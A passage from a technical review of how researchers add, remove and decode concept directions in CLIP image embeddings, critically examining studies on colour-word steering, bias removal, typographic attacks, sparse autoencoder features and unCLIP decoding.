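Uselis and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 between concepts. With overlaps this small, correcting for any one concept would barely lengthen the step, but the overlaps add up across concepts. Suppose that a researcher wants to protect 100 concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other, and that each has a cosine of 0.09 with u. The squared overlaps sum to 100 × 0.0081 = 0.81, so the corrected step is as long as for a single concept with a cosine of 0.9. Protecting more concepts therefore reduces the edit's side effects in principle, but it also lengthens the step.

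If the vectors used to add concepts differ from those used to read them, the formula still gives the shortest step that produces the desired change in scores, with u and w as the two readout vectors. That step may not resemble the difference between the embeddings of any two real pictures.

### Why long steps are risky

Suppose that an embedding has length one and the step added to it is at right angles to it. If the step is corrected to protect a related concept, and the two concept vectors have a cosine of 0.6, raising the target concept's score by 0.1 takes a step of length 0.125. This turns the embedding by 7 degrees after rescaling. At a cosine of 0.9, the step has length 0.229 and the turn is 13 degrees. Raising the score by 0.5 would turn the embedding by 32 degrees at a cosine of 0.6 and 49 degrees at 0.9. Two unrelated photographs in ViT-B/32 are only about 62 degrees apart, so a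 strong edit that protects a closely related concept can turn an embedding by most of that angle.

Rescaling also changes the scores of concepts that the step did not touch. A step of length 0.5 at right angles to a unit-length embedding makes it about 12% longer, and rescaling then shrinks every score by about 11%. The unaffected captions keep their order, but the gaps between their scores narrow, which changes CLIP's probabilities. Recording the scores before and after rescaling separates this effect from real entanglement.

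CLIP learned from real images and captions, whose embeddings fill only part of the sphere, so its scores elsewhere may mean little. The mixture model of Yu and colleagues can be used to check a perturbed embedding, because it assigns a low likelihood to points far from all the clusters of real embeddings. A researcher could compute the likelihood at each perturbation strength and stop when it falls below the range for real images. However, in one test on MS-COCO, a threshold that kept 95% of the ordinary examples also accepted 48% of the outliers.

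Very strong edits also make the readout useless, even with a panel of other concepts. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, the experiments stopped when the target concept reached a probability of 0.9999, because beyond that point both methods usually put all the probability on a single item.

### Steering colours and words in CLIP

The Stroop test shows people a colour word in ink of another colour, such as RED in blue, and asks them to name the ink. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave this test to several models and then edited the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32. Their basic set has 100 images, with ten colour words in each of ten ink colours, so word and ink conflict in 90 of them. On these 90, CLIP matched the image with the right word caption, such as "The text says RED", 97.8% of the time,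 but with the right ink caption, such as "The text is written in red color", only 20% of the time. When the letters blended into the background and were unreadable, CLIP got the colour right every time.

To build a vector for a concept such as red ink, which they call a chunk, Teker and colleagues take four steps:

1. Collect the embeddings of the images that share the concept.
2. Compute how much each dimension of the embedding varies across these images.
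3. Sort the dimensions into a low-variance and a high-variance group with a clustering algorithm, and set the high-variance group to zero.
4. Average what is left.

To turn red into blue, the edit subtracts the red chunk from the image embedding, adds the blue chunk and rescales the result to length one. This is like adding the difference between the average embeddings for blue and red, except that a filter first removes some dimensions from each average. Errors can arise because each concept has its own filter. If a dimension passes the filter for blue but not for red, the edit adds blue's entire average in that dimension, including the part common to every image.

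The study edited the embedding of each of the 90 conflicting images towards nine targets. An edit counted as a success if the new embedding was closer to the target's caption than to the source's. The margin below is the difference between the new embedding's similarities to the two captions.

| Edit | Success rate | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| ink colour | 36.7% | −0.0017 |
| written word | 100% | +0.0934 |
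| both | 100% | +0.1172 |

Using different captions for the ink colour raised the success rate of colour edits to at most 41.1%. In a sweep of strengths from 0.25 to 2, edits of the word, alone or with the colour, improved up to a strength of about 1.5 and then levelled off. Edits of the colour alone stayed near chance and became unstable above 1.5.

Teker and colleagues conclude that CLIP represents words along strong, separable directions and ink colours along weak, entangled ones. They report average lengths of 6.36 for the word vectors and 2.99 for the colour vectors, and an average cosine of 0.79 between colour vectors. Length alone does not explain why colour edits fail, since a colour edit at double strength is almost as long as a word edit at normal strength and still does not work. The high cosine is weaker evidence of entanglement than it looks, because all the images show one word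 on a white background, and uncentred averages of such similar images will point in similar directions regardless of ink colour. Subtracting one average from another removes much of this shared part.

The ink captions may also be a poor measure of ink colour. Before any edit, the best-matching caption named the wrong ink for 80% of the conflicting images, whereas the linear probes of Koishigarina and colleagues recovered colours from CLIP's embeddings of simple scenes almost perfectly. An edit could therefore change the ink colour along the direction a probe would use but hardly change the caption scores. Running a probe on the edited embeddings would show whether this happened.

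The study also lacks some controls. Success depends only on the source and target captions, so the results don't show whether a third colour scored higher than the target, or whether editing the ink colour also changed the word. The paper does not compare the margin with its value before the edit. One of the nine target colours is always the colour named by the written word, which CLIP tends to favour even without the edit.

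The paper also describes two different ways of building the vectors. The main text uses all images with a given ink or word, while the appendix uses only those in which the two match. In the matching images, red ink always comes with the word RED, so the chunks for the ink and the word would be identical, which the reported lengths rule out. The main text is therefore probably right, but that means the edited images also helped to build the vectors, and the study has no held-out contexts. The reported lengths are also too large for differences between averages of unit-length embeddings, which cannot exceed 2. Teker and colleagues must have measured them before rescaling the embeddings, and the paper leaves it unclear which version they edited. The finding that CLIP responds much more readily to word edits is probably safe, given a success rate of 100%, but the claim that its colours are entangled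 is not.

### Adding a text difference to an image

An older experiment has a stricter definition of success. Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, collected about 6,000 pictures that each show a subject, a relation and an object, such as a cat sitting on grass. Some 18,000 requests ask for a change to one of the three, for example from "cat" to "dog". The method computes

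x′ = image + λ · (text("dog") − text("cat"))

and returns the picture in the collection, other than the original, whose embedding is closest to x′. A separate image-text model then judges whether the result fits the full caption, "A dog is sitting on the grass". A success therefore requires the right change and no change to the other two elements.

At a strength of 1, the natural setting, the method succeeded on 15.9% of requests, less than half the 35.4% it reached at a strength of 3. Searching directly with the correct caption succeeded 65.9% of the time, which gives a practical ceiling. In the failures, the picture often had the right new object but a different relation.

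The image embeddings seem to be part of the difficulty. Replacing the picture with its closest caption before adding the same text difference gave a success rate of 39.7%. Training one extra linear layer on each encoder with COCO captions raised the result for images to 48.2%, now at a strength of exactly 1. In the retrained space, text differences turned one caption into another 82.4% of the time. An alternative text encoder reached 94.4% on captions but did no better on images (47.5%). Regular structure in the text embeddings is therefore not enough, because the image embeddings must contain a matching direction. This is evidence against the simple model where a concept has the same offset in both modalities.

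Couairon and colleagues also averaged the difference over whole captions instead of using single words. This raised the result for CLIP to 53.5% at a strength of 1.5. But these captions came from the test set, so the gain may not hold for new captions, as they acknowledge.

### Adding one image to another

The vector can also be the embedding of a whole image. In *SMIC*, a paper on compressing image collections, Bachard and Maugey (2024) combine two image embeddings as f(x₁) + α · f(x₂), rescale the sum to a length of about 20, and pass it to a generator that makes images from CLIP image embeddings. As α rises from 0.25 to 2, people gradually appear in a landscape, and as α falls from −0.125 to −1, a river gradually disappears. A project page, *semantic operations in CLIP latent space*, shows more sequences of this kind.

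At high strengths, part of the original landscape disappears. Some loss is unavoidable because the sum has a fixed length. With α = 2, the second picture has twice the weight of the first, so the result should look more like the second. The additions also failed for some pairs of pictures. Bachard and Maugey attribute this to combinations that CLIP never saw in training, but do not check this explanation against the training data.

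Every image embedding contains the overall mean, so subtracting one image embedding from another at full strength also removes the mean. A typical ViT-B/32 image embedding has a cosine of about 0.68 with the mean. If the two pictures are otherwise unrelated, adding the second at full strength raises this to 0.80, subtracting it at half strength lowers it to 0.39, and subtracting it at full strength lowers it to 0. No ordinary photograph has a cosine of 0 with the mean, and rescaling the result corrects only its length. This may be why *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) obtained sensible mixtures by averaging two image embeddings but peculiar pictures by subtracting one from the other. Subtracting the centred embedding of the second picture, from which the mean has already been removed, would leave the mean in place.

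Bachard and Maugey say they prove that sums of embeddings correspond to sums of meanings, but their evidence consists of example pictures. They do not count failures or score any other concepts. The vector they add is less specific than a concept direction because it is the embedding of a photograph of people, which also includes a background, lighting and a camera angle. If the sky changes when the people appear, the new sky may have come from that photograph rather than from CLIP entangling people with weather. Adding the difference of means between photographs of the same places with and without people would remove most of this ambiguity.

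## Experiments that remove a concept from an embedding

Researchers also remove concepts from embeddings and check what else changes. If CLIP classifies birds equally well after they remove all information about the background, its bird scores did not depend on the background. Removing a concept can also stop a classifier from using gender or keep violent content out of an image generator's output.

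### Orthogonal projection

The standard method is orthogonal projection. For a concept direction w of length one, it computes

x′ = x − (x · w) · w

The dot product x · w is the embedding's position along w, and the formula subtracts that amount. Steering moves every embedding by the same vector, but projection moves each one by a different amount so that they all end up at 0 along w. After projection, a portrait with glasses and one without have the same position on the glasses direction.

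Some concepts need several directions. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, handle them with the matrix

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and the columns of A are the embeddings of captions that describe the unwanted concept, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The edited embedding is P₀x. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the columns, because otherwise the formula would subtract the part they share twice.

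Projection weakens any concept that shares the removed direction. In the earlier example, the directions u = (1, 0) for "old" and w = (0.6, 0.8) for "glasses" have a cosine of 0.6. Removing w from an embedding at (1, 0) leaves (0.64, −0.48), so the age score falls from 1 to 0.64 although the aim was only to remove glasses. In general, for cosine c, a fraction 1 − c² of the score survives, the same factor as for a corrected steering step. A new classifier trained on edited embeddings could recover part of the loss. The edited point is still 0.8 from the origin, so the new classifier could measure an age difference of 0.8 where the old one measures 0.64.

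The choice of columns in A also affects what the projection removes. Raw caption embeddings contain much of the mean, so projecting out both the male and the female caption removes much of it along with gender. Projecting out only the difference between the two embeddings would limit the removal to gender.

Editing the images has nearly the same effect as editing the captions. Because P₀ is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, (P₀x) · y, x · (P₀y) and (P₀x) · (P₀y) are all equal. The ranking of captions can change only if the edited captions are then rescaled to length one, since a caption that lost more of its length is scaled up more.

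A cruder method deletes the numbers in CLIP's embeddings that correlate most with gender. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) argues that this inevitably degrades the embeddings because it discards so much information. A single number usually contributes to many concepts, so deleting it damages all of them.

### Making a classifier ignore background or gender

The usual tests are again Waterbirds, where the unwanted concept is the background, and CelebA, where the label is blond or dark hair and the unwanted concept is now gender. The gap between average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group indicates how much a classifier relies on the unwanted concept.

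Chuang and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity between the label captions and captions for the unwanted concept. The caption for one hair colour had a similarity of 0.83 with the male caption and 0.78 with the female one, while the other hair colour had 0.77 and 0.85. One type of bird had similarities of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, and the other had 0.65 and 0.70. All these values are high because caption embeddings share a large mean, but the differences of 0.05 to 0.09 suggest that each label leans towards one gender or background.

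They then tried plain projection and a calibrated version. The calibration uses pairs of captions that should become identical once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". It looks for a matrix that stays close to P₀ and also brings the two members of each pair together. The solution is

P* = P₀ · (I + (λ/|S|) · Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

where S is the set of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the two embeddings in a pair, and λ sets the strength. The added factor shrinks directions according to how much the pairs differ along them. If the weighted sum of squared differences along a direction is 9, the direction shrinks to a tenth of its length. If the sum is 0.1, the direction keeps 91%. Calibration therefore catches parts of the gender difference that the original captions missed, without deleting every direction that contains a trace of it.

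*Linear Spaces of Meanings* adds a simpler method based on ideal words. The method takes one caption for each combination of label and unwanted concept and averages the caption embeddings over the unwanted concept. If the embeddings factor, the vectors for land and water cancel in the average and leave the label. The table compares the methods on CLIP ViT-L/14, in percent.

| Method | Worst group: Waterbirds | Worst group: CelebA | Average: Waterbirds | Average: CelebA | Gap: Waterbirds | Gap: CelebA |
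|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no removal (zero-shot) | 45.3 | 72.8 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 39.1 | 14.9 |
| plain projection | 61.4 | 71.1 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| calibrated projection | 68.8 | 76.1 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 15.7 | 10.1 |
| ideal words | 64.6 | 83.9 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 23.3 | 1.6 |

The plain-projection result for Waterbirds may be wrong. Chuang and colleagues report the same three figures for a different encoder on CelebA, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

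On CelebA, plain projection slightly widened the gap. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of describing a concept with a few captions. Another possible reason is that captions and images encode the concept along different directions. In the slanted grid, the text step is (1, 2) from house to car and (2, 0) from blue to red. Suppose the colour step in the image embeddings is (2, −1), which compensates for the slant. The score of the object classifier (1, 2) then doesn't depend on the image's colour, because (1, 2) · (2, −1) = 0. Projecting out the text colour direction turns the classifier into (0, 2), whose score changes by −2 with the image's colour, so the projection creates the dependence it was meant to remove. Averaging over colours would have left the classifier at (1, 2).

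This may be why ideal words did so well on CelebA, where they raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points and lowered average accuracy by only 2. On Waterbirds, calibrated projection closed more of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy than ideal words did, perhaps because the word "waterbird" refers to water, and averaging over backgrounds cannot remove a reference that is part of the label.

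The image embeddings contain enough information to do better. Chuang and colleagues quote results for an adapter, a small network trained on CLIP's embeddings with labelled examples, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds and 84.6% on CelebA. Much of the remaining gap on Waterbirds therefore comes from the caption-based classifier, and background and bird are more separable in the image embeddings than the table suggests.

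Removing a general concept can also help when adding a more specific one. In another experiment, *Linear Spaces of Meanings* searches for pictures of a particular item of clothing in a described setting, given five photographs of the item. The method embeds a caption such as "A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtracts the mean image embedding of all shirts, and adds the mean image embedding of the particular shirt. This scored 37.0 on a scale where 100 means that the right picture always comes first. A method that trains a new word for each item scored 28.4, and adding the particular shirt without subtracting the general one scored 22.1. The subtraction clearly helps, but it removes both the general idea of a shirt and the mean that all image embeddings share, and the experiment does not show which of these removals improved the score.

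### Separating spelling from meaning

CLIP confuses written words with the things they name. For example, sticking a note reading "iPad" on an apple shifts CLIP's prediction towards an iPad. This is called a typographic attack. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) investigated whether the image embedding still stores spelling separately from meaning.

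Two initial tests examined how CLIP ViT-B/32 represents writing and meaning. In the first, CLIP used only its image encoder to match ImageNet photographs with pictures of their written class names. It succeeded 10.6% of the time, far above chance, so writing and meaning overlap to some extent. In the second, CLIP saw a picture of a string and had to pick the matching string out of 20,000. It succeeded 62% of the time for nonsense strings and 76% for real words. Nonsense strings have no meaning to rely on, so CLIP must also encode letters as such.

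Materzyńska and colleagues then trained matrices that reduce the 512 numbers of an embedding to fewer. The training data were ImageNet photographs, copies of them with a word or nonsense string written on top, and pictures of the strings alone. The "forget to spell" matrix learned to bring each photograph close to its copy with writing and to push the written string away. The "learn to spell" matrix learned the reverse. A penalty kept each matrix close to orthogonal, so that it picked out a subspace and did not distort the space. The best size was 256 dimensions for forgetting and 64 for spelling. Results for the forgetting matrix, in percent correct, were:

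| Test | Original CLIP | Spelling removed |
|---|---|---|
| class of an ordinary photograph | 56.7 | 50.4 |
| class of a photograph with a string written on it | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| real word written on a photograph | 62.6 | 0.2 |
| object in 180 photographs of typographic attacks | 49.4 | 77.2 |

After the removal, CLIP could no longer read the word on an attack photograph, and it recognised the objects in these photographs much better. The training used only computer-drawn writing, so this gain also shows that the subspace covers writing in real scenes.

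The matrix lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 6.3 points. This may be because spelling and meaning share some directions, as in the age and glasses example, or because the matrix discards half of the embedding's dimensions. The paper does not compare it with a random projection of the same size, which would help separate the two explanations. Without the penalty, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 12.9%.

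The spelling subspace is the clearer evidence of separability. Even when training only rewarded matching pictures of text with the right strings, and did not penalise recognising objects, the 64 dimensions retained almost no information about objects (1% accuracy on ordinary photographs). They also gave higher accuracy than the full embedding at reading real words on photographs (84% against 63%). This fits the strong word directions that Teker and colleagues found in the Stroop images.

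### Subspaces for nouns and adjectives

Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, look for a broader division, between what a picture shows and how it looks. They assume that nouns mostly name objects and that adjectives mostly describe appearance. Their data are single words from WordNet, a dictionary database, including 112,219 nouns and 18,021 adjectives. For nouns, they choose k orthonormal directions, the columns of a matrix W, that maximise

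(1 − λ) · ‖WᵀX_N‖² − λ · Σ ‖WᵀX_j‖²

Here X_N contains the embeddings of the nouns, and the sum runs over adjectives, verbs and adverbs. The solution is the k leading eigenvectors of a single matrix, so the method needs no training. With λ = 0 it would find the directions along which nouns vary most. The experiments use λ = ½, which favours a direction if nouns extend further along it than the other word classes combined, after adjusting for the size of each class. Oldfield and colleagues calculate this on a flat approximation of the sphere around the mean embedding, then map the result back to the sphere.

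One experiment removes appearance from an embedding by projecting it onto the space orthogonal to the adjective subspace. Painters' names make a good test because a CLIP-based image generator responds to them with an unpredictable mix of portraits of the painter and works in the painter's style. Removing the noun component left the style, while removing the adjective component left the person. This second edit stops a generator from imitating artists, but it also restricts ordinary adjectives, since a prompt for a shiny or snowy scene uses the same subspace.

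A narrower subspace reduced this side effect. Oldfield and colleagues built it from the names of 830 artists and protected all four word classes. In their pictures, removing it blocked the imitation of artists' styles but preserved descriptions with adjectives. It also worked for the painter Qi Baishi, who was not on the list, so the subspace seems to capture something general about artists' names. The evidence for these removals consists of example pictures, and Oldfield and colleagues note that the edit does not guarantee the original prompt's composition.

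The paper also classifies images inside the noun subspace, which should help if the subspace keeps objects and drops style. Accuracy with ViT-B/32 rose on 14 of 15 datasets, for example from 56.5% to 57.8% on ImageNet. But the noun subspace had 500 of the embedding's 512 dimensions, so the edit removed only about a dozen directions. The largest gain, from 37.8% to 44.7%, was on a dataset of facial expressions, where an object subspace has no obvious reason to help. These results show that discarding a few directions is harmless or mildly useful, but they are weak evidence that CLIP separates objects from appearance.

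### Switching off single features

A sparse autoencoder allows a more selective edit than projection. It computes the feature strengths z of an embedding v, and from them the reconstruction v̂:

z = σ(E(v − b)), v̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ sets weak features to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. To remove feature j, a researcher sets z_j to zero before decoding, which subtracts the original value of z_j times column j from the decoded embedding. If the feature was inactive, nothing changes.

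Suppose a portrait of an old person with glasses has the embedding u + w = (1.6, 0.8), with the same two directions as before. Projecting out w leaves (0.64, −0.48), which weakens age. Switching off the glasses feature leaves u = (1, 0), with age intact, but this embedding still has a score of 0.6 for glasses because "old" overlaps with "glasses". A researcher therefore has to choose between bringing the unwanted score to zero and protecting the related concept. The reconstruction v̂ also differs from v even if every feature stays on, so a fair test compares the edited embedding with v̂ or adds the reconstruction error back.

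All this assumes that the autoencoder has found the right features. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders with 65,536 features on activations inside image encoders. They gave each feature two scores. Interpretability measures how closely the feature's activity across many images follows CLIP's score for the best-matching concept word. For steerability, they switched the feature on for a blank white image, passed the result to another model, and checked whether the output matched that word. The other model was either LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, or an unCLIP decoder, a diffusion model that draws an image from a CLIP image embedding. The shares of features above and below the average scores were:

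| Features | LLaVA | unCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| interpretable and steerable | 18.84% | 11.88% |
| interpretable only | 19.87% | 14.53% |
| steerable only | 25.03% | 42.76% |
| neither | 36.26% | 30.84% |

The 11.88% figure depends on using the average as the cut-off. For LLaVA, Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a lower cut-off for steerability, the average score of CLIP's own neurons, which raised the share of features that passed both tests from 18.84% to 29.14%. A more robust finding is that choosing an interpretable feature does not ensure that an edit will work. In the unCLIP experiment, 45% of the interpretable features were steerable, compared with 58% of the others.

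These scores measure the effect of switching a feature on, which may differ from the effect of removing it. Kulkarni and colleagues also switched off the LLaVA autoencoder's features one at a time. Removing a feature that scored low on both measures raised the reconstruction error about eleven times as much as removing one that was interpretable but not steerable. Much of what CLIP encodes therefore seems to lie in features that nobody can name, so removing only the named features may miss parts of a concept.

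The effect of an edit also depends on the model that receives the edited activations. For 1,329 concepts that appeared in both experiments, the steerability scores for LLaVA and unCLIP had a correlation of only 0.06. The two models use different CLIP versions and layers, which could also explain the low correlation. Either way, a failed edit in one model is poor evidence about CLIP in general.

Some concepts also have no feature. The autoencoder covered 96.3% of a set of 1,197 basic visual concepts, but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore build a combined model by deleting the lowest-scoring features and training new ones for named concepts that the remaining features don't cover. On average, interpretability rose by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. Part of this gain is automatic, because deleting the lowest-scoring features raises the average.

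In *TEVI*, Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) use a caption to decide which features to keep. They first tested the idea on a small CLIP model trained on pictures of handwritten digits with six known attributes, such as colour and thickness. They fixed each feature's direction to the text embedding of one attribute value. When they switched off the three features for thickness, the accuracy of reading thickness from the embedding fell to about chance, while accuracy for the other five attributes stayed close to its original level. The removal was clean, but the dataset had only 26 attribute values, which were largely independent by design.

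For photographs, a small network reads the caption's embedding and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The edited embedding is D(z ⊙ m) + b, where m is this list of numbers and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask can only weaken features that the image already has, so it cannot copy the caption into the image embedding. Mahajan and colleagues took 1,061 images whose captions name two objects and edited each embedding once for each object. The result was closer to the chosen object than to the other one 79.4% of the time. With a similar mask applied directly to the embedding's coordinates, the figure was 55.6%, and chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the features separate objects better than the raw coordinates do.

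Better separation hardly helped in image search. With CLIP ViT-B/16, the method raised the share of images whose correct caption ranked first from 20.4% to 24.5% on a set of detailed descriptions, but applying the mask to the raw embedding raised it to 24.3%. Search accuracy can therefore improve without clean removal, so it is not a substitute for measuring off-target effects. The method also trained the text encoder further, and its tests used CLIP models trained on about 12 million image-text pairs, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's models.

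### Cluster directions and attention heads

The mixture model of Yu and colleagues provides another set of candidate directions, one for each cluster of embeddings on the sphere. They whiten an embedding and remove or amplify its component along a cluster's centre μ. They then restore the original length, undo the whitening, and generate an image from the result with an unCLIP decoder. In their example, removing the component for "cat" made the cat disappear from the image, and amplifying it strengthened the cat.

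Whitening changes the meaning of the removal. In the original coordinates, and before the length is restored, the edit is

x′ = x − s · Σ^(1/2) μ, with s = μ · Σ^(−1/2) (x − m)

where m is the mean embedding, Σ is the covariance matrix and s is the cat score. The score of any other concept then changes in proportion to its covariance with the cat score across the images that define Σ. If sofas often appear with cats, removing "cat" also lowers the score for "sofa". An ordinary projection depends on the angle between two directions, whereas this one depends on how often the concepts occur together in the data. It is thorough, but it is likely to remove the usual surroundings of a concept too. Yu and colleagues show pictures and do not score other concepts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

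*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) edits the image encoder itself. Each attention head in a vision transformer collects information from the patches of a picture, and a matrix determines what information the head passes on. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, one that the head reads from and one that it writes to. Each pair has a singular value that gives the strength of the connection. The method describes each writing direction as a combination of a few concept words. In one head of OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the strongest direction matched shades of red, and in another it matched winter scenes. Setting a singular value to zero suppresses that connection for every image, and raising it amplifies the associated concept.

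The method needs no images, so correlations in a test collection cannot distort the directions. Gentile and colleagues report that such edits reduced CLIP's reliance on misleading correlations and its sensitivity to unsafe content. As with the Varimax directions, the method itself makes the directions within a head perpendicular, so their right angles do not show that the concepts are separable. Several heads may also contribute to the same concept, so suppressing one direction would then weaken the concept without removing it.

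### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Removing a concept from a whole model can distort harmless concepts nearby. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) studied three methods that remove unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SafeCLIP retrains CLIP so that unsafe captions move towards safe ones. UCE rewrites weights in the generator's cross-attention layers, and Receler attaches small "eraser" networks to those layers. All three aim for a result similar to that of projecting a direction out of an embedding, though none of them uses that method.

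After SafeCLIP had removed violent imagery, the prompt "A painting of a child sitting on a red floor with a red background" produced a dog in place of the child. Vice and colleagues suggest that "red" lies close to "blood" in the embedding space. In another example, both the knife and the meat were missing from an image of a chef slicing meat.

To measure the damage, they took seven classes of unsafe content and had a language model suggest ten harmless neighbours for each, such as "gut-wrenching laughter" and "shooting for the stars". They compared each concept with the model's embedding or picture for an empty prompt, since many removal methods push unwanted concepts towards it. A higher score means that the concept has moved closer to the empty prompt. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.) The averages over the seven classes were:

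| Method | Part of the model it edits | Removed concepts | Harmless neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | generator | 18.3 | 13.5 |
| Receler | generator | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| SafeCLIP | CLIP | 16.6 | 17.5 |

The neighbouring concepts moved about as far as the concepts the methods were meant to remove. With all three methods, the neighbours of harassment moved further than harassment itself. Receler and UCE leave CLIP unchanged, so their side effects must come from the edited generator. SafeCLIP's distortion is already present in the text embeddings. A shared direction in CLIP could contribute to both effects, because the generator's layers take CLIP's embeddings as input, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

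The comparison also lacks concepts unrelated to the removed ones. If "a bowl of fruit" moved as far as the neighbours did, the damage would be general rather than specific to neighbours. Many of the chosen neighbours are figures of speech that contain a violent or alarming word, which is a harder test than an ordinary scene with a knife in it.

Vice and colleagues propose a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. A detector checks each prompt, and the system blends in the picture for a safe alternative only if the detector finds unsafe content. Other prompts produce the same pictures as before, unless the detector flags them by mistake. The projection that uses Oldfield and colleagues' adjective subspace could likewise be applied only to prompts that name an artist.

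## Turning perturbed embeddings into pictures

After changing an embedding, researchers can also use an image generator to turn it into a picture. The picture can show changes that a table of caption scores misses, because the table covers only the concepts on its list. For example, when they change a face's embedding to make the face look older, the picture may also show a new background or a different expression.

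### The unCLIP decoder

The most direct tool is the unCLIP decoder, which *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh et al., 2022) introduced as part of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's text-to-image system. Normally, a separate network called the prior predicts an image embedding from a caption, and the decoder generates a picture from that embedding. Perturbation analysis does not need the prior, because researchers can encode a photograph with CLIP, change the embedding and pass it straight to the decoder.

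The decoder adds the embedding to the vector for the current denoising step, and also turns it into four extra tokens that it processes alongside the tokens of a caption. The caption is optional, and a test of the embedding should omit it, because it could supply information that the embedding lacks. The decoder produces an image of 64 × 64 pixels, which two further networks enlarge to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels without using the embedding or the caption.

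Many pictures fit the same embedding, since its 1,024 numbers cannot determine every pixel. Ramesh and colleagues therefore describe an image by its embedding, which contains what CLIP recognises, and by the starting noise from which the decoder reproduces that particular image. They find the noise by running the denoising process backwards from the image. With both, the decoder redraws the image accurately. If it instead adds fresh noise along the way, it draws variations. In variations of a surrealist painting containing a clock, the clock and the style survived while less essential details changed. Features that stay the same across many variations are probably in the embedding, while those that change are either missing from it or ignored by the decoder.

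### Moving along a caption difference

Ramesh and colleagues edit a photograph, for example of an adult lion, in four steps:

1. Compute the image embedding z of the photograph.
2. Embed a caption for the photograph and one for the desired result, such as "a photo of lion cub". Subtract the first from the second and scale the difference to length one. Call it d.
3. Rotate z towards d by spherical interpolation, which moves along the surface of the sphere.
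4. Decode the rotated embedding from the photograph's own starting noise.

The rotation is

slerp(z, d, θ) = [sin((1 − θ)Ω) · z + sin(θΩ) · d] / sin Ω

where Ω is the angle between z and d. The setting θ rises from 0 to a maximum that is usually between 0.25 and 0.50. In the published examples, the lion becomes a cub, a Victorian house becomes a modern one and a winter landscape turns to autumn.

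If z and d are at right angles, θ = 0.25 turns the embedding by 22.5 degrees and θ = 0.50 by 45 degrees. Adding d to a unit-length z at strengths of 0.41 and 1, and then rescaling, gives the same results, so spherical interpolation is the usual steering edit with evenly spaced angles. These turns are large, since two unrelated photographs in ViT-B/32 are only about 62 degrees apart. Scaling d to length one also discards the size of the difference between the captions, so a subtle change of wording produces as large a step as a drastic one.

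Ramesh and colleagues support this method with example pictures and do not count failures or unwanted changes. They also report that the edits worked well when they replaced the original photograph's caption with "a photo" or left it out. The resulting vectors are much less specific than the difference between two matched captions. If the decoder draws convincing pictures from these as well, a convincing picture is weak evidence that a direction is precise. The image-search test by Couairon and colleagues, which required the rest of the scene to stay the same, was much harder to pass.

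### When the picture and the caption scores disagree

Ramesh and colleagues also decoded embeddings that CLIP misclassifies. They used photographs of a Granny Smith apple with a written label on it, the typographic attack described earlier, and compared three captions:

| Photograph | "Granny Smith" | "iPod" | "Pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| apple labelled "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
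| apple labelled "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

The decoder usually drew apples from the embedding of the second photograph and never drew an iPod. So the embedding still contained the apple, although CLIP assigned the apple label almost no probability.

CLIP's scale factor explains part of the contrast. If the factor is at its cap of 100, a difference of about 0.085 (ln(4,999)/100) between the two cosines is enough to give probabilities of 99.98% and 0.02%. A small movement in an embedding can therefore reverse the probabilities completely while the decoded picture hardly changes. This is a good reason to report the change in cosine as well as in probability.

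Decoded pictures can also show how much detail different parts of the embedding hold. Ramesh and colleagues found the directions along which image embeddings vary most, rebuilt embeddings from the leading 20 to 320 of these directions, and decoded them. One scene showed food and perhaps a container when rebuilt from few directions, and these became tomatoes and a bottle as more were added. So an edit that discards directions with little variation may preserve the general type of object but lose its particular form.

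The decoder did worse at putting attributes on the right objects. When Ramesh and colleagues encoded and redrew three difficult pictures, the decoder mixed up the colours of two objects in two of the pictures and did not reliably reproduce the objects' relative sizes in the third. The embeddings came from real images, so the prior cannot have caused these errors. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that CLIP's embedding does not explicitly bind attributes to objects.

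That explanation now looks incomplete. The linear probes of Koishigarina and colleagues read the colours of individual objects from CLIP image embeddings with at least 95% accuracy, though only in simple artificial scenes and with a different CLIP model. The embedding may therefore contain information about which colour belongs to which object, in a form that the decoder never learned to use. This is plausible if CLIP follows no general rule for binding colours to objects, because the decoder would then have to learn each combination separately. When a decoded picture has swapped colours, a probe on the same embedding is needed to tell whether the embedding or the decoder lost the binding.

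### Equal steps with unequal effects

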